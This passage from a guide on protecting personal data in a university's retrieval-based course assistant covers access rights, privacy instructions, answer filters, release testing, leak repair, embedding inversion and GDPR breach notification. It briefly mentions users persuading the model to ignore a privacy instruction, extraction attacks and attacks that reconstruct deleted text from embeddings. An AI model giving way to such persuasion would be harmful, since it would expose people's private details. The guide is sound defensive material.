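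Access rights are the strongest of these controls. The software labels each chunk with the groups that may read it. When someone asks a question, the software takes the person's groups from the login, not from the chat, and searches only the chunks those groups may read. For anyone outside a chunk's permitted groups, the chance of fetching it, p, is zero, so no wording of the question can make the model repeat it. The operator can also withdraw a right in minutes, without editing or re-indexing a document.

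These checks don't protect private information if the access rights they copy are too broad or out of date. Bodea and colleagues note that employees in many organisations can open every stored document. An assistant that follows such rights can show a colleague's sick note to anyone who asks. Rights also go out of date when people change jobs. Saved answers can bypass the check on the original chunk if the software stores an answer for a personnel officer and reuses it for the next person who asks something similar. There is little published evidence on how well such systems work. On scales from 0 to 1, the review gives access control 0.65 for the attention it has received and 0.17 for the maturity of the research.

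Access rights normally apply to whole documents, so they cannot hide an incidental detail from someone who may read the rest. All 43 students are allowed to read the lecture transcript, so checking their rights at retrieval does not keep the remark about Maria from any of them.

In principle, the operator can cover such cases by adding an instruction such as "Do not reveal personal information about students" to every prompt. In the experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a similar instruction cut disclosures by about two-thirds. If it worked equally well in the example assistant, the chance that a detail on a popular subject gets out during a term would fall from 63 to 28 per cent. That is a large reduction for one added sentence, but no one should promise Maria protection on that basis, because the model has to recognise the remark as private each time and a user can try to persuade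 it to ignore the instruction.

Answer filters check the model's answer before the user sees it. They are good at stopping phone numbers, email addresses and long copied passages, but they miss whatever their detection methods miss. A filter that looks for names will pass "one student had an extension because of surgery", and one that looks for copied wording will miss a paraphrase, as in the test by Liu and colleagues. Blocking a list of known secrets would catch more, but the operator would then have to store and protect that list.

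Filters also block harmless answers. A filter with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent would wrongly block about 60 of the term's 2,000 answers. It would catch perhaps two disclosures, the number expected if screening has missed ten details on average subjects. Students will soon ask for the filter to be turned off if it keeps blocking good answers about Gibbs energy.

A public assistant can't use the strongest control, which is restricting retrieval according to each user's rights. Everyone has the same rights, and often there isn't even a login, so a chunk is either open to all users or closed to all of them. Closing it to everyone has the same effect on answers as removing it, but leaves the text in the index, where a security fault could expose it. If the chunk stays open, the remaining controls are instructions and filters, which act only after the search has fetched the private detail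 and sometimes fail. With thousands of users, occasional failures become likely. Nearly the same limits apply to a course assistant, because its students all have the same rights to the course material.

An operator can still use access rights where a course has distinct groups. For example, invigilators may need to look up exam arrangements for disabled students. If those records were in the students' index with an access label on each chunk, one wrong label would expose a student's disability to the whole class. Storing them in a separate index with its own login, which the students' assistant never searches, removes that risk.

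## Testing before release and repairing a leak

A release test checks the finished assistant for private details that every earlier screening method missed. It can also reveal faults outside the screening, such as software that indexed the folder of uncleaned files. The operator should run the test on a copy that students cannot reach, first checking the stored text and then asking the assistant questions.

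### Reading a random sample

The operator exports the list of chunks from the index, has a program pick 300 at random, and reads the stored text of each. The operator should read this stored text instead of the original files because the search fetches its text from the index.

Suppose none of the 300 chunks contains a private detail. If a share r of all chunks were affected, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is just under 1 per cent, a value statisticians call the 95 per cent upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of chunks read gives nearly the same limit. In the example assistant, 1 per cent is 100 chunks. Since 200 chunks were affected before screening, a clean sample shows with reasonable confidence only that screening removed at least about half of them.

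| Chunks read, with no private detail found | Reading time | Upper limit on affected chunks in 10,000 | Chance of missing all of them if 10 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | about 300 | 90% |
| 300 | 2.5 hours | about 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 28 | 35% |
| 3,000 | 25 hours | 8 | 3% |

These figures assume that the reader notices every private detail. If she notices nine in ten, her 300 chunks count as 270, and the upper limit rises to 1.1 per cent.

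A random sample also includes few chunks from small sources. On average, a random sample of 300 chunks from the example assistant includes 207 from transcripts and three from student reports. The operator can read all 100 report chunks separately in under an hour.

If the sample contains a private detail, deleting that chunk is not enough. One affected chunk in a sample of 300 suggests about 33 in the whole collection, and there could be more than 150. The operator should also find out why screening missed the detail, screen that source again, and draw a new sample.

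### Searching for names and asking questions

The next step is to search the index for every name on the class lists for the terms in the collection, and for everything that reviewers removed. If they cut "Okafor" and "dialysis" from a forum post, neither word should still appear. A match may come from an overlapping chunk or a second copy of the thread. The operator can also enter phrases such as "a student's illness" or "my private number" into the assistant's own search and read the 50 nearest chunks. The list of removed details also needs protection, since it puts everything the operator wanted to hide in one file.

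The tester next asks ordinary questions, taken from earlier terms or tutorial sheets, and should save the fetched chunks as well as each answer, because the model repeats only some of what it receives. Suppose ten affected chunks remain, all on popular subjects (p = 0.005 and q = 0.1). A hundred questions have a 99 per cent chance of fetching at least one of them, but only a 39 per cent chance of producing an answer that repeats a detail.

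For a hundred questions, the search fetches at most 1,000 different chunks, which take about eight hours to read. Reading 1,000 random chunks takes the same time and gives a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Reading the fetched chunks is therefore much better for popular subjects and about as good for average ones.

The tester then uses an ordinary student account to ask about people, with questions such as "Why did Maria get an extension?" and "Who missed the third quiz?", and a question about each name on the class list. The test should also include follow-up questions, because earlier turns can affect later answers, and a few different kinds of extraction attacks, because a model that resists one may fail against another.

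### Planting markers

A marker is an invented private remark that looks like a real one, such as "Yes, Tobias Quillfeather, take another week, I know about your knee." The operator first checks that nobody at the university has that name.

Planting markers in copies of the raw files before screening makes it possible to measure how well screening works. If screening removes all 20 markers, its recall is probably at least 86 per cent, by the same 95 per cent standard. At 86 per cent, 28 of the example assistant's 200 details would remain. Removing all of 60 markers would raise the lower limit to 95 per cent. The result applies only to details that resemble the markers, so some markers should have misspelled names, phone numbers written as words, or an illness with no name at all. Reviewers should not know which remarks are markers.

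A tester can add markers to the test index after screening to see what the assistant does with a private detail that screening missed. The tester asks ordinary questions and counts how often the search fetches a marker and how often the model repeats it. The share of fetched markers that the model repeats is an estimate of q for ordinary use, which the published experiments do not provide. If the search fetches markers 60 times and the model repeats none, q is probably below 5 per cent. A detail on a popular subject would then have at most a 39 per cent chance of leaking in a term, compared with 63 per cent at q = 0.1.

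The operator deletes the test copy afterwards. In the live index, a marker would be false information about a student who does not exist.

### Deciding whether to release

Passing these tests does not make a leak unlikely. If ten affected chunks remain, a sample of 300 misses them all about 74 per cent of the time. If each has the 63 per cent chance of disclosure worked out earlier, the chance that the assistant discloses at least one during the term is 1 − 0.37¹⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Even if all ten are on average subjects, the chance is still about 86 per cent. An operator who has passed the test can say that screening did not fail badly, but should not promise students that the assistant will never reveal anything about them.

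Whether to release a chatbot depends on how much harm a leak could do and how quickly somebody could repair it. Releasing a course assistant to the enrolled class is defensible if the most likely leak is an old grade and someone is available to deal with reports. It is much harder to defend if the documents describe patients, crime victims or children's family troubles. In that case the operator should leave out any source that nobody has read in full.

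Making the collection smaller often helps more than testing it more thoroughly. The example assistant has about 4,600 chunks of transcripts from earlier terms. Removing them leaves 2,300 transcript chunks, and one person can read all of those in about 19 hours. Students lose some older explanations, but the lecturer has probably repeated many of them this term. The operator also no longer needs consent from students recorded in earlier classes.

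Before the test begins, the team should write down which findings would stop the release, because after weeks of work it will be tempted to explain away a single private remark.

### Keeping the collection clean

A test result applies only to the collection tested, and staff at Trinity added material two to four times a week. New files should go into a holding folder, where someone screens them before moving them to the folder that the assistant reads. The operator should repeat the marker tests after changing the converter, because a new one can let in hidden text, and after changing the language model, because that can change q.

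The Datenschutzkonferenz requires operators to check regularly that their documents are accurate, current and complete, and a reviewer can look for private details at the same time. The regulators add that ordinary deletion schedules work for both the documents and the index. For example, an operator could set every announcement to expire at the end of term.

One named person should be responsible for the collection, with a deputy for holidays. That person needs the authority to switch off a source, or the whole assistant, without waiting for a meeting. If the lecturer, the IT department and the supplier share responsibility, each may assume that another is dealing with a reported leak.

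A button under every answer lets students report private information at once. If the button raised the share of students who report a leak from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance that ten disclosures would all go unreported would fall from 60 to 11 per cent. But the person whose details leaked may never use the assistant, so the course page should also give the address of a contact outside the course.

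People may also object before anything leaks. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, their rights under the GDPR cover the documents, the index, prompts and answers. A guest speaker could ask what the collection contains about him and have it corrected or deleted. Searching for his name would miss a phrase like "my old boss, the one who got sued", so the owner should ask him which occasions he is worried about.

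### Stopping a leak and deleting every copy

When someone reports a leak, the owner first has to stop the answer from appearing again. A filter for the leaked words is quick to add but will miss a paraphrase. Excluding the source from the search is safer. If nobody knows the source yet, the owner should switch off the assistant.

Next, the owner looks up which chunks the search fetched for the answer. If the software did not record them, searching the index for the leaked words and for passages with similar meanings should find the source. The remark may also appear in a neighbouring chunk or another document.

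The owner needs the logs to find out who saw the detail, so she should note the times and user sessions before deleting anything. She should not copy the private detail into emails or support tickets, because each copy would also have to be deleted.

| Where a copy remains | What to do |
|---|---|
| The document, and the recording or web page it came from | Edit or withdraw it, then check the assistant's source links |
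| Chunks | Delete every chunk with the detail, including overlapping neighbours |
| Embeddings | Rebuild the index from the cleaned documents and delete the old index files |
| Caches | Clear saved answers and saved search results |
| Conversations and logs | Delete the affected answers and prompts, and ask the supplier to do the same |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after restoring one |

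Saved conversations are easy to overlook when repairing a leak. If a student reopens an old chat, the software may send the earlier answer back to the model, which can then repeat a detail that is no longer in the collection.

Editing one file inside a backup is often impractical. Instead, the owner can keep a list of the deleted chunks' numbers, without their text, and delete those chunks again if anyone restores an old backup.

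A colleague may also have loaded the same transcripts into another assistant, or a search engine may have stored the page. The owner should write to whoever holds a copy, give its exact location, and check again a few weeks later. The Epstein survivors allege that AI tools kept giving out their details after the Justice Department withdrew the files.

### Why embeddings need deleting too

An embedding can still reveal private information after the text is deleted. Nobody can read it directly, but a trained program can partly turn it back into text. The program guesses a sentence, computes the embedding of its guess, compares this with the stored embedding, and revises the guess.

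In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Using embeddings from an OpenAI model, it recovered the exact text of 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts, 24.5 per cent of general prompts and 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at either end. Training the program took about 60 hours on five powerful graphics processors, which a university laboratory or a determined criminal could manage.

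These results do not show that an attacker could rebuild a lecture transcript. The health prompts were questions people might ask a chatbot, not patient records, and Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive wording such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have made them easier to reconstruct. They did not measure how often the attack recovered names. The example assistant's chunks are also about ten times as long as their texts, so an attacker is much less likely to recover one exactly. Elaasar and Lopes recommend applying the same kind of access and retention rules to embeddings as to their source text, which seems sensible even if an attacker would recover only fragments.

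Deleting an embedding does not always remove it from the database's files. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, a popular database for embeddings, and deleted 500 of them in the normal way. The database no longer returned those records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings, almost unchanged, from its index file. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, had no delete function. In a third product, Weaviate, they could not read the embeddings directly, but the files grew after the deletion, which suggests that the data was still there.

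Chakraborttii and colleagues then tried to rebuild text from deleted embeddings. They recovered 25.5 per cent of the names and 46.4 per cent of the places from 98 biographies of living people, but almost nothing from intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand. Many people with Wikipedia biographies are well known, so a program may guess their names more easily than a student's. An attacker would also need access to the stored files, for example through a stolen backup or a security fault.

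They propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when a record must be deleted. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key recoverable. For a collection of 10,000 chunks, building a new index from the cleaned documents and deleting the old files is simpler. Given the results with ChromaDB, an operator who deletes single entries instead should ask the supplier when the data is erased from the disk.

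BayLfD considers embeddings of personal data to normally still be personal data, because a search for similar meanings allows conclusions about the content even if nobody reconstructs the text. For example, someone with a stored embedding could compare it with the embeddings of "Maria had an operation" and "Maria was on holiday" and see which is closer. The signal would be weak in a chunk mostly about fugacity but stronger in a short forum post. The regulator tells public bodies to prevent both unauthorised access to the index and reconstruction of the text from it.

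### Notifying regulators and the people affected

According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, a personal data breach under the GDPR is a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. This can happen without a break-in, so an operator should treat a private detail in a chatbot's answer as a possible breach and consult the data protection officer.

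Article 33 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the controller to notify the regulator promptly, and if possible within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. *Guidelines 09/2022* (2022), from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The board also expects controllers to investigate promptly, so an operator gains little time by putting off opening a student's report.

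The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken or planned. It must also give a contact and, where possible, the approximate numbers of people and records affected. If some of this is not yet known, the controller can send it later in stages. A supplier that acts as a processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must document every breach, even one it does not have to report. According to Thomas Helbing, the controller must also inform the people affected if the risk to them is high.

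The European Commission has proposed extending the notification deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) noted that negotiations would begin only after the Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the change becomes law, operators should plan for 72 hours.

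FERPA has no comparable deadline. *The PowerSchool Cyber Attack*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, quotes the US Education Department as saying it has no authority to make institutions notify a student directly of an unauthorised disclosure. The institution must record the disclosure so that a student who inspects her education record will find out about it, but few students are likely to look.

Every US state also has its own breach law. CoSN's *Student Data Privacy* (2024), a guide from an association for school technology staff, says these laws very likely cover only unauthorised access that could cause financial harm or identity theft. They would probably cover a leaked social security number but not a leak about Maria's operation.

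The university should usually tell Maria anyway, so that she can decide what to say to classmates and doesn't have to learn about the leak from one of them. A checklist from the Education Department's privacy advice centre, PTAC (2012), recommends a response plan with clearly defined roles. The university can use the plan to name who decides whether to tell the people affected.

### One leak from report to closure

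Suppose the example assistant belongs to a university in the European Union. At 9:40 on a Monday, a student called Jonas asks whether he can hand in a lab report late if he is ill. The assistant explains the rule and adds that the lecturer once gave Maria an extra week because of her operation. Jonas presses the button to report the answer.

Ines, who owns the collection, reads the report at 10:00 and stops the assistant from searching any lecture transcripts. Students can still get answers from the slides and forum threads.

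By 10:30 she has used the log to trace the remark to a chunk from the ninth lecture. The next chunk overlaps with it and also contains the remark. She is now reasonably certain that there has been a breach, so the 72 hours run until 10:30 on Thursday. She informs the data protection officer.

The search has fetched one of the two chunks for 12 questions this term, and two of the answers mentioned the operation. The IT office matches those two sessions to Jonas and another student, Petra, who had posted a screenshot of her answer to the seven other members of her study group. Ines asks both students to delete their copies and not to pass the information on, and Petra forwards the request to the group. Six of the seven reply that they have deleted the screenshot. Ines cannot check this, so she records the deletions as unconfirmed.

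On Tuesday, the data protection officer decides that the university must notify the regulator, because the answers revealed health information to people who know Maria. In the notification, the university reports one affected person and nine known readers, and discloses that old backups still contain the remark. The officer also considers the risk high enough to require telling Maria, and phones her the same day. Maria asks the university not to raise it in class.

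Ines also finds out why screening failed. The software had flagged the remark, but a reviewer had approved every "Maria" in the collection because the lectures discuss the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer. Ines reads the other 30 passages with that name and finds one more private remark about the student.

On Wednesday she cuts both remarks from the transcripts and the recordings, builds a new index, and deletes the old index files. She clears the saved answers, deletes the two conversations, and asks the company that runs the model to delete its copies. She then asks Jonas's question in 20 wordings and 10 questions about Maria, and reads every chunk the search fetches. None contains a private detail, so the transcripts go back into the search on Thursday morning.

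The company confirms its deletion the following week. The last backup with the old index expires 30 days after the repair. Ines sends the regulator a final update and closes the case. She keeps a record of the times, the cause and the measures taken, but leaves out what Maria's operation was for.
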